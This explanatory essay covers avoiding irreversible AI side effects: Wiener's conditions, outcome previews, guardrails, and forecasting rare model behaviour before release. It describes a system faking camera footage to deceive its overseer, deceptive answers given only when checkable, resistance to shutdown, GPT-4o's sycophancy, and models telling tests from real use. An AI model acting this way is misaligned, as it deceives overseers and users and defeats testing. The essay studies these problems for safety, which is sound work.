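# Avoiding irreversible side effects of AI by predicting, slowing or undoing its actions, and what this costs in usefulness

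## Wiener's warning and the four conditions for irreversible harm

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, a side effect is a change that a system causes but was not instructed to make. Most side effects are trivial, and people fix them afterwards. A few are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them with the available means and an acceptable amount of effort or money, such as the loss of a database that had no backup. The subject has become more practical as developers have moved from systems that only answer questions to agents, which act on a computer or in the world.

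One response is to get the instruction right, which is hard because the goal a system actually receives or trains on, its proxy objective, only approximates what people want. Another is to accept an imperfect goal and use avoidance strategies. People can forecast what the system will do, slow it down enough for someone to stop it, keep its effects reversible, or limit how hard it pursues the goal. All of these strategies make the system less useful, through delay, added human labour, good actions blocked along with bad ones, or tasks that nobody attempts. The case for any one of them depends on how much harm it prevents compared with how much usefulness it takes away.

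### The Midas story

The story of King Midas is the usual illustration of a wrong goal. In Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (Brookes More's 1922 translation), the god Bacchus lets Midas choose a reward for returning Silenus to him, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. He is delighted when it works on a twig, a stone and an apple. But when he tries to eat, the bread stiffens in his hand and the wine turns to liquid gold in his mouth. He begs for pardon, and Bacchus sends him to wash at the source of a river near Sardis, which takes the gift away.

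AI researchers tend to tell a harsher version of the Midas story than Ovid's. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Midas also turns his daughter to gold; Ovid mentions no daughter. In *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Midas dies of starvation, according to a review published by AI and Faith. Russell calls the general difficulty "the old King Midas problem", as Conn (2016) reported in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, as Midas cared about being able to eat, the result may be very bad. Later mathematical work has made this claim precise.

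In both endings, Midas makes the same wish with the same lack of foresight, and it takes effect equally fast. The endings differ only in whether anyone can reverse the effect, which determines whether Midas goes hungry for a while or dies. But Ovid's remedy removes the whole power, including its good uses, and the river carries the gold into the neighbouring fields, which stay hard with it.

### The warning of 1960

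The classic statement of the problem for machines is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960). Wiener disputed the assumption that people can correct a machine at any time because nothing comes out of it that they did not put in. His counterexample was checkers programs that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, could beat the person who had programmed them.

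Wiener granted that people may, in principle, eventually understand everything a machine does, but he worried that they might understand it too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, even if he can explain the crash afterwards. Wiener therefore argued that if people rely on a machine they cannot interrupt, because its action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" in time, they need to be certain that its purpose is the one they want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

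Wiener's sentence is a conditional, and its "if" clause explains why people cannot effectively interfere with the machine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes the sentence with an ellipsis in place of the words about speed and irrevocability. The shortened version still applies only to machines with which people cannot effectively interfere, but it omits the reason they cannot. The cut makes sense in a chapter about giving AI systems the right values. The missing words matter more for avoidance strategies because they name what a designer could change: the speed of the action, its irrevocability and the lack of data. The full sentence contains four conditions.

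| Condition | Meaning | Wording of 1960 | In Ovid's Midas story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong purpose | The system's goal differs from what people want | "a colorful imitation" | Midas wants wealth and asks for a golden touch |
| Unforeseen reaction | Nobody foresaw how the system would carry out the instruction | "we have not the data" | Midas does not think of meals; Bacchus expects harm and grants the wish anyway |
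| No time to intervene | The effect is complete before anyone can stop it | "so fast" | Bread hardens at a touch |
| Irreversible effect | Nobody can undo the result at acceptable cost | "irrevocable" | Does not hold: the river removes the gift |

Lasting harm of the King Midas kind requires all four conditions. They are a slightly generous reading of Wiener's sentence. Nobody can call back an "irrevocable" action once it has begun, but people might still be able to repair its effects. Wiener also doesn't separate missing information from missing time, since in his sentence people lack the data because the machine is fast.

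Wiener's examples separate the ability to notice a problem from the ability to act on it. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because no sensation tells him what position his body is in. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The harm is slow, and he could stop production on any morning of those six months, but he has no sign that he should. It therefore makes sense to measure the intervention window from the first sign of a harmful action, not from its start, to the moment its effect is complete. The sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water, has the opposite problem. He can see the flood, but he would probably drown before he found the spell to stop it.

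No published list seems to be called the "King Midas conditions". Russell and a co-author come fairly close in a passage that Conn quotes, where they trace the risk to the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. This covers every condition except the time to intervene. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, sort research directions under comprehension, instruction and control, which correspond roughly to foresight, purpose and intervention. They have no category for undoing, perhaps because their subject is human extinction.

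### Why one failed condition is enough

Since lasting harm needs all four conditions, its probability is a product:

P(lasting harm) = P(wrong purpose) × P(unforeseen, given a wrong purpose) × P(no time, given both) × P(irreversible, given all of these)

If any factor is zero, so is the product. Halving one factor halves the risk whatever the others are, so a designer can work on whichever is easiest to reduce. But the factors may not be independent. A more capable system is likely to be faster and harder to predict, and people who trust an undo button may stop checking what they approve.

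This structure appeals to anyone who doubts that people can state a purpose correctly. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, sees very little chance of specifying objectives completely and correctly once AI systems leave the laboratory, and notes that people always use a genie's third wish to undo the first two. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which the designer of a sufficiently capable agent would need to supply an impractically large amount of information to make its objective safe, while limiting the agent's capability can avert catastrophe and still allow valuable outcomes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) links the Midas problem to strict maximisation, because a system pushed harder towards a single value is more likely to exploit a loophole in how people measure it.

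Formal verification does not solve this problem either, because a proof that a system meets its specification is only as good as the specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes this point and instead proposes a guardrail that blocks an action when the probability of violating any plausible reading of the specification passes a threshold. People then do not have to settle which reading is right, but the guardrail will block some harmless actions because they might violate a reading nobody intended.

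Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about its purpose, rather than to leave the purpose wrong and prevent the harm by other means. A machine given Midas's wish would then ask him whether he was sure. In a passage that AI and Faith quotes from *Human Compatible*, Russell allows that fixed objectives can work if they are complete and correct, or "if the machinery can easily be reset". He thereby accepts the logic of the four conditions, since a reset could be enough even if the objective were wrong. But he argues that neither alternative will last as AI grows more powerful, partly because a system with a fixed goal will resist attempts to switch it off.

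Others are pessimistic about the remaining conditions one at a time. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans, even when they know its final goals. A forecast can still prevent harm without naming the action, if it shows that the outcome contains something people would refuse. A weak chess player cannot predict a master's moves but can predict the result of the game quite reliably, and Midas could have foreseen the harm in his wish by thinking ahead to his next meal. Yampolskiy's argument does apply when the harm is something nobody would think to look for.

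Stopping a machine and reversing its actions also have limits. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works if people recognise the danger in time, can locate the components responsible, and can interrupt them without creating a greater hazard. Even then, other people and systems may already have acted on the machine's outputs, and switching it off does not undo those actions. The paper accepts that shutdown is practical and effective in many settings, particularly where a system has clear boundaries and its operators have tested the procedure. The objection is therefore a reason not to treat an off switch as a guarantee, but it doesn't settle how much an imperfect switch is worth.

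### What a check costs

Wiener saw that control and capability conflict. In a passage on slavery, he observed that a master wants his slave to be both intelligent, so that he can help, and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He gave the example of a clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman and must often have dominated him.

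The fear in that passage is of domination, not of lost output. Read from the master's side, though, it is also the first statement that control reduces usefulness. If a servant may do only what the master has understood and approved, the master's understanding limits what the servant can contribute. The word "complete" leaves room for giving up some capability in return for some control, which raises the question of how much capability must be given up for a given amount of control.

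A small model makes the exchange explicit. It is an illustration with invented numbers, which nobody has measured. An agent performs tasks one at a time. A harmless task yields a value *v*, a harmful one loses *L*, and a task is harmful with probability *p*. Someone can add a check, which costs *c* per task. Its catch rate *d* is the share of harmful actions that it stops, and its false block rate *f* is the share of harmless actions that it stops. A stopped task yields nothing and loses nothing. The average value per task is then

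- without the check: (1 − p)·v − p·L
- with the check: (1 − p)·(1 − f)·v − p·(1 − d)·L − c

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the check pays when

p·d·L > (1 − p)·f·v + c

The left side of the inequality is the harm prevented, and the right side is the good work blocked plus the resources spent on checking. Avoidance strategies change different variables. A better forecast or more time to intervene raises *d*, while a way to undo the damage reduces *L* to the resources needed for the repair.

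Take v = 10, p = 0.001, d = 0.8, f = 0.02 and c = 1.

| Loss from a harmful task (L) | Value per task, no check | Value per task, with check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.99 | 8.59 |
| 5,000 | 4.99 | 7.79 |
| 20,000 | −10.01 | 4.79 |

The check breaks even at an L of about 1,500, so it loses money at L = 1,000 and makes money at L = 5,000. Nearly all of its cost here is the labour of checking, and blocking good work costs only 0.20 per task. A check that stopped a fifth of harmless actions would raise the break-even point to about 3,750.

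At L = 20,000 the agent is not worth running unchecked, because the average task does more harm than good, but with the check each task is worth 4.79. For any loss between roughly 10,000 and 44,000, the agent is likewise worth running only with the check. In that range the check does not reduce usefulness overall, because without it people would have to do the work themselves or leave it undone.

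So far the model counts value per task, not time. Suppose each action takes 2 seconds and a human review takes 30. Reviewing every action then cuts the agent's speed from 1,800 actions an hour to about 112. With an endless queue of tasks and L = 5,000, the unchecked agent produces about 8,980 units of value an hour and the checked one about 876, even though each checked task is worth more. The loss has to reach about 9,560 before the checked agent produces more value per hour, and at almost that point the unchecked agent stops being worth running. If there are fewer than 112 tasks an hour to do, review doesn't reduce throughput. Extra reviewers working in parallel can also restore the speed, but each review still subtracts *c* from the task's value.

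The model's weakest inputs are the probability *p* and the loss *L*. For an irreversible loss, there may be no sensible value for *L*, and an average over many tasks means little if one bad outcome ends the series. The probability is hard to estimate precisely enough. With *L* at 5,000, the check is no longer worthwhile once *p* falls from 10 in 10,000 to about 3 in 10,000, and an operator would have to watch many thousands of tasks to tell those two rates apart.

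## Showing the likely outcome before a command is carried out

The most direct way to guard against unforeseen effects is to have the system predict them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its best-known form in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. His "genie-with-a-preview" takes a command, predicts the main results of carrying it out, and asks for confirmation before it acts. The preview doesn't correct a faulty purpose, but it gives someone a chance to notice the fault.

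### Genies, oracles and sovereigns

Bostrom distinguishes types of AI system partly by how much they do without further orders. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign pursues a standing goal in the world without waiting for commands.

Bostrom considers it a largely illusory advantage of a genie over a sovereign that its owner can issue a new command to stop or to undo the last one. If the genie's final goal has become to carry out its existing command, it will disregard any later order. A preview comes before the action, so it doesn't depend on stopping a machine that is already running, but the machine must still forecast honestly and wait for its owner's answer.

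Bostrom notes that a sovereign could also offer a preview. Until the user approves, a genie with a preview is in effect an oracle answering the question "what would happen if you did this?" After its owner approves a summary, the genie carries out the plan itself, whereas an oracle's owner has to carry it out and can inspect each step. Bostrom doubts that the genie's extra speed and convenience are worth giving up the tighter confinement possible with an oracle. But he is writing about superintelligence. A software agent that does hundreds of small jobs a day would lose most of its usefulness if a person had to carry out every step.

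### From command to execution

Russell's version of the Midas story, told in his interview with Conn, contains a complete preview. When the king makes his wish, the robot asks, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" It adds that Midas probably wouldn't like that, and offers to turn to gold only the things he points at while saying a magic word.

| Step | Midas and the robot | What can fail |
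|---|---|---|
| Command | Midas asks for everything to turn to gold | He leaves out whatever he takes for granted |
| Forecast | The robot works out what the wish would do | Its model of the world lacks the feature that matters |
| Display | It names food, drink and relatives | It omits or buries the result he would object to |
| Judgement | Midas decides whether he still wants this | He misunderstands, or approves out of habit |
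| Execution | The robot gilds only what he points at | The result departs from the forecast, or the robot acts without waiting |

A preview that leads to a better command loses less usefulness than a plain veto. In the simple model of a check given earlier, a stopped task yields nothing, but here the counter-offer lets Midas avoid a bad wish and still get most of the gold he wanted.

A forecast can mislead the user if the model behind it leaves out something relevant. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. On an abstract model of the circuit board, containing every feature that people thought relevant, the algorithm would have produced a standalone oscillator. On the real board, it turned the printed circuit tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. A preview computed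 on the abstract model would have shown an ordinary oscillator, and even a careful user would have approved it.

The display has a different weakness, because someone or something must choose which few of thousands of results to show. Soares imagines a system that asks its operators about features its training data did not cover. It might spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second about differences in elevation, and not ask whether people need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest. The preview in Russell's story works better, partly because the robot already has a good idea of what people care about, including most of what Midas's wish left out. It therefore shows him the effects on his food and relatives and omits the effect on his door handles.

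Katja Grace made this objection in *Superintelligence 15*, her notes of December 2014 for a reading group on Bostrom's book. She considers a genie that tries hard to do what its user wants but has some of the user's values wrong. Its plans will probably contain nothing blatantly awful, so whatever ruins the outcome is likely to be a subtle detail of a large and complicated future. The genie would point out that detail only if it suspected that the user might mind it. A preview therefore helps when the genie has identified a feature and is unsure whether the user would hate it. If the genie is wrong about the user's values and has no idea how, the preview will probably leave the detail out.

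This seems right for a machine that is trying to please. It applies less well to one that follows commands literally, which may accurately predict that Midas's dinner will turn to gold but have an objective that gives the dinner no weight. A preview can then reveal even an obvious harm, provided the machine doesn't choose what to show. A fixed checklist, covering what the command will delete and whom it will pay, removes that choice but misses anything nobody thought to list.

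Someone has to read the preview, and Grace points out that a person who must give consent has to be there to give it. Checking in once a day might reduce efficiency very little, but if the person had to understand every decision about how the machine uses its internal resources, it could become extremely slow. Even a loss of efficiency that is minor compared with a catastrophe could leave supervised systems unable to compete with autonomous ones, especially if supervision mainly guards against unlikely disasters.

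Bostrom also sees a political drawback. A project's sponsors who have agreed to accept whatever an impartial system decides may become less willing to defer to it if a preview shows that they would do badly. This drawback is real but looks small if the preview has a decent chance of catching a catastrophe.

### Whether predictability makes a system useless

A broader objection is that the better users can predict a machine's actions, the less useful it is. Soares observes that a superintelligent machine would be useful for finding plans and shortcuts its programmers never thought of, but that the same ability may bring unexpected side effects. If a user could predict every step the machine would take, she could have written the plan herself, and the machine would save her only the labour of carrying it out.

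Saving labour is valuable even when the outcome is entirely predictable, which is why people buy dishwashers. The argument applies when a system's value lies in the plan it produces, as in a search for a new drug or a faster algorithm.

Yampolskiy's impossibility proof in *Unpredictability of AI* relies on much the same idea. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the machine. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

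The proof covers less than its conclusion suggests, because it applies only to a person who predicts every decision unaided. A person might still be able to predict some of the decisions, use a second machine to predict them, or check a plan that the first machine has already disclosed. Checking a plan can be far easier than finding one. Bostrom gives the example of a mathematical proof, which might take superhuman insight to discover but only a mechanical procedure to verify. Where checking every answer would take too much work, he suggests checking a random sample, though a deceptive system may answer correctly only when it predicts that people could check.

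Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately analyses the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He grants that people can verify and fully control a static tic-tac-toe program. For the worst case, he concludes that "safer" AI is the most anyone can hope for, and that this is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. The standard is lower for a payment system or a company database, where a preview that catches most harmful commands could easily be worth the loss in usefulness.

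The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky traces the underlying worry to the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do. His well-known reply again uses chess. A spectator who can't predict any of a champion's moves can still expect him to beat an amateur. Similarly, a user can know what result a machine will produce even if she could never have devised its methods.

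The reply works for predicting success but much less well for predicting side effects. The spectator is confident that the champion will win because the champion wants to win and is good at it. Neither reason helps the spectator predict how many pawns will be left on the board, because the champion doesn't care about that. Likewise, knowing that an AI system is competent at its task gives the user no reassurance about its side effects. The problem is easy to miss in chess because the rules confine every move to the board and a sacrificed queen doesn't matter once the game is over.

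In Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a man in a wheelchair has a device that brings about whatever outcome he specifies. His mother is in a burning building, so he asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her shattered body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. In both cases, a forecast that she would soon be outside the building would have been correct but would not have shown her death. The device also avoids outcomes in which the user presses its "regret button", but a burning beam flattens him before he can press it.

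In a note he added in 2024, Yudkowsky says that the parable is about the complexity of human values, not about what an advanced AI could predict. It is therefore no evidence that forecasts must fail, though it does show how much a forecast would need to contain. He writes that "you cannot predict, in advance, which of your values will be needed" to judge the route a genie takes.

There is a partial solution for irreversible effects. An effect that nobody can undo will still be there at the end, so a sufficiently full description of the final state would include it, even without describing the steps that led there. The mother dies because of the route, for example, but her death is also a fact about the world afterwards. A preview could therefore concentrate on what will be permanently different and leave the machine free to use methods its user would never have thought of. The description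 may leave out temporary harms, such as a fright or a short outage, but these matter less here. It would still be difficult to decide which of the countless facts about the final state to look at.

Some working agents already simulate how a web page or computer will respond before they act, so previews are practical for small steps. A statistical forecast from a model's test results predicts how often the model will behave badly over many uses, not what a particular command will do.

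### The diamond and the camera

A forecast can address the right fact and still mislead if it predicts only how that fact will look. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examine this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the diamond's owner to follow. The owner watches through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then searches for a sequence after which the picture looks right.

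If the predicted camera footage shows the diamond in place, the diamond is usually safe. But suppose that in one sequence of actions a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The footage looks the same, and the forecast of it is accurate. To predict it correctly, the system presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal workings, but the owner sees only the footage and can't tell that the diamond is gone.

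An obvious remedy is to train another component, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal workings and answer the question "is the diamond still in the vault?" People can train it on cases where they know the answer, but a reporter could pass this training in two ways. It could translate what the predictor's model contains, or it could work out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two answers differ only when the footage is misleading and the person is wrong, and in those cases people can't supply correct labels. Extra cameras make the footage harder to fake, but a plan that faked the footage from all of them would raise the same difficulty. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a training method that would work even in the worst case, but they don't claim to have found one.

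The likelihood of such a deception depends on how the system chooses its plans. If it makes a plan and then shows a preview, a misleading preview would be largely accidental. If it searches until the preview looks good, it will favour plans that look good, including those that aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 candidate plan in 1,000 looks good without being good, and that the system picks at random among plans that pass. On an easy task, where half of all candidates are good, only about 0.2% of the plans that pass are bad. On a hard task, where 1 candidate in 10,000 is good, about 91% are bad. The preview stops more than 99% of bad plans in both cases, but it is least trustworthy on hard problems, where people most want a machine that can find plans they couldn't.

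A reporter, the tool that translates a system's forecast into human terms, may also fail when the system changes its model of the world. Soares describes programmers who train a system to make diamond by labelling outcomes by how many carbon atoms are bonded to four others. If the system later adopts a nuclear model of physics, built from protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool that used to find carbon atoms in its model may find none. A more accurate forecast could thus make the preview worse, because nobody has updated the reporter to match the new model.

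### A forecaster without goals

Bostrom's genie would both forecast the outcome of a command and carry it out, so a faulty goal could distort the forecast as well as the action. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes separating these roles. Its "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without pursuing any goal in the world. A world model generates competing causal theories of the data and gives more weight to those that are short and fit the data well. An inference machine then uses these theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true.

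This system would supply the probabilities for the guardrail described earlier, which blocks an action that is too likely to break any plausible reading of the rules. Each check would take computing time, but it wouldn't have to wait for a person to read a preview.

Several design choices are meant to keep the system from having goals. Training uses a fixed objective and a static dataset, so the system gains nothing by changing the world. It keeps no memory between queries. Users can also ask for a forecast that assumes nobody will ever see it, which prevents the system from choosing among self-fulfilling predictions. That assumption suits a preview well, because the user wants to know what will happen if the command goes ahead.

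The proposal also addresses the diamond problem by having the system treat a claim's truth as one possible cause of someone writing it, alongside others such as the writer's intentions. The system would then assign separate probabilities to "someone wrote X" and "X is true". For the vault, it would assign one probability to the camera showing a diamond and another to the diamond being there. The hope is that a preference for short theories will lead the system to keep such variables separate. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had worried, however, that a model of what people believe could be simpler to learn than a translation of everything the predictor represents. A preference for simplicity could then favour the wrong reporter, and it would take an experiment to find out which effect is stronger.

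The paper also acknowledges that its training method might miss whole families of good theories. It compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter, where only visiting every spot would guarantee finding them all. Giving the system all existing scientific theories would help, but not with a harm that no existing theory covers.

The estimates themselves will also contain errors, and the paper's remedy is to use a stricter threshold when the system is less certain. This costs usefulness, and the earlier model gives an idea of how much. If *v* and *L* mean what they did there and *h* is the estimated chance of harm, blocking is the better choice when

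h > v / (v + L)

With v = 10 and L = 5,000, the threshold is about 0.2%, so an action with an estimated risk of 0.05% should go ahead. But if the estimate is uncertain and its range extends to 0.5%, a guardrail that uses the upper end will block the action. For a loss of 1,000,000, the threshold falls to about 1 in 100,000, and the guardrail would have to be confident that an action's risk was below that before allowing it. The guardrail would therefore probably block good work most often where the possible losses are largest, which is also where there is the least data.

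Allowing for many readings of a rule adds to the problem. If there were 20 plausible readings and each wrongly ruled out 1% of harmless actions independently of the others, the guardrail would block about 18% of harmless actions. Real readings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the paper does not estimate it. The proposal is a research plan with no equations and no trial of the guardrail on an agent, and it gives no figure for the share of harmful actions the guardrail would block.

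The paper suggests adapting existing language models as guardrails in the near term, but says they are not perfectly reliable. It leaves open whether even the full system could guarantee safety against a powerful agent that hides its goals, and says stronger guarantees would probably require limits on how developers build the agent. The forecaster's own lack of goals also depends on how people use it because, according to the paper, an operator could turn it into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next query.

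## Forecasting a model's rare behaviour before release

A preview shows what one command would do, and some agents simulate each action before taking it. A company about to release a language model needs a broader forecast of how often the model will misbehave across all the requests people make. If the forecast is bad, the company can fix the model, delay its release or not release it.

### What a clean test proves

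If a developer runs *n* independent tests and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. This 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean a million failures a day at a billion daily requests. The developer would need 3 billion clean tests to bring that upper bound down to one failure a day. The true rate may be far lower, but even a fault that occurs once in a million requests would appear about 1,000 times a day, and 3,000 tests would have only a 0.3% chance of finding it.

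Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that do not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also ask how thoroughly the trial looked for such effects, because the bound covers only failures that the tests would have detected.

A failure can be rare because few people send the request that triggers it, or because the model only occasionally gives a bad answer to a common request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the second kind by sending 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

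An automated judge classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for about 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors. The 74% figure is therefore less certain, though a single answer per request is clearly too few to establish that a model is safe.

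### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to learn more from a test that produces no harmful answers. Some queries in such a test still come closer than others to producing a harmful answer, and the method, developed mostly at the AI company Anthropic, uses those differences in five steps.

1. Collect between 100 and 1,000 queries of the kind the released model will receive.
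2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. Testers can sample many answers and count the bad ones, or, much more cheaply, compute the model's probability of producing one specified bad answer.
3. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p).
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
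5. Extend the line. Among *n* queries, the highest score should be near the point that a share of 1/n exceeds, so ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. Converting this back gives the forecast probability for the worst query.

The line is based on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the relationship in step 4 approximately linear.

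The risk can grow quickly as the number of queries rises. Suppose, as an invented example, that the top 1% of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. The power of ten in these odds has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the method it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | Forecast probability for the worst query |
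|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 45% |

The forecast is sensitive to the measurements it is based on. Changing the second measurement from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would change the forecast for 100,000 queries by a factor of fifty, to about 0.03%.

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the results for much larger ones. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table converts the average logarithmic errors into factors, so 50 means forecasts were typically 50 times too high or too low.

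| Forecast | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |

The tail method is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error, a factor of 50, is large. Its forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that share and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error could make little practical difference. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter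 because they could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

In a smaller and more realistic test, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the forecast for the worst query was typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. They also varied an assistant's setup instructions and forecast how often it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action. Those forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but the questions were artificial and multiple-choice.

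None of these tests extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and Jones and colleagues have no evidence that the line on their graph stays straight that far, although they suggest that reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation on the graph.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers that step 2 requires. They alter a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

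They also used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%, with good results. This test was easier than Jones's because it extrapolated to little more than twice as many queries, and because a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request on both sides.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method moves in stages towards prompts that produce worse behaviour, then multiplies the probabilities of the stages. As few as 200 queries can be enough, but the researchers tested it only on overlong and repetitive answers. They warn that the probabilities depend on artificially generated prompts, so they do not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in real use.

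### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had noticed the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

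OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how testing before release failed to predict that a model update would be sycophantic. Offline tests, which ran the model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company considered holding the update back because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest miss was that OpenAI had trusted automated tests and user trials over its human testers.

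A larger version of the same tests would probably not have helped. The behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to notice within two days, but the tests didn't measure it. The 3/n bound and extrapolation from the worst queries can help only with behaviour that someone has decided to measure.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the main signal holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test with users relied on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well on it. In terms of the four conditions, the wrong purpose and the failure to foresee its effects were linked, because user approval was part of both the goal and the test.

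In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, revise its training and standing instructions, and let more users test models before release. In the second post, it added sycophancy tests and an "alpha" phase for volunteers to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.

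### When real use differs from the tests

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They note that this assumption can fail when people find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to its defences. OpenAI found that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made sycophancy more dangerous than it would have been in a tool for writing code.

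Even rewording a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the target model's safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from less than 1 in a million to 19%. This is the most extreme of 25 results, so it is weak evidence of the average effect, but a service with millions of users will receive many more than 25 versions of a common request.

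### Models that recognise tests

A forecast also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which may be false if the model can tell the two apart. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could do so by showing complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. Depending on the group of tests, the copy classified 98.9% to 100% of test transcripts as tests, but it classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

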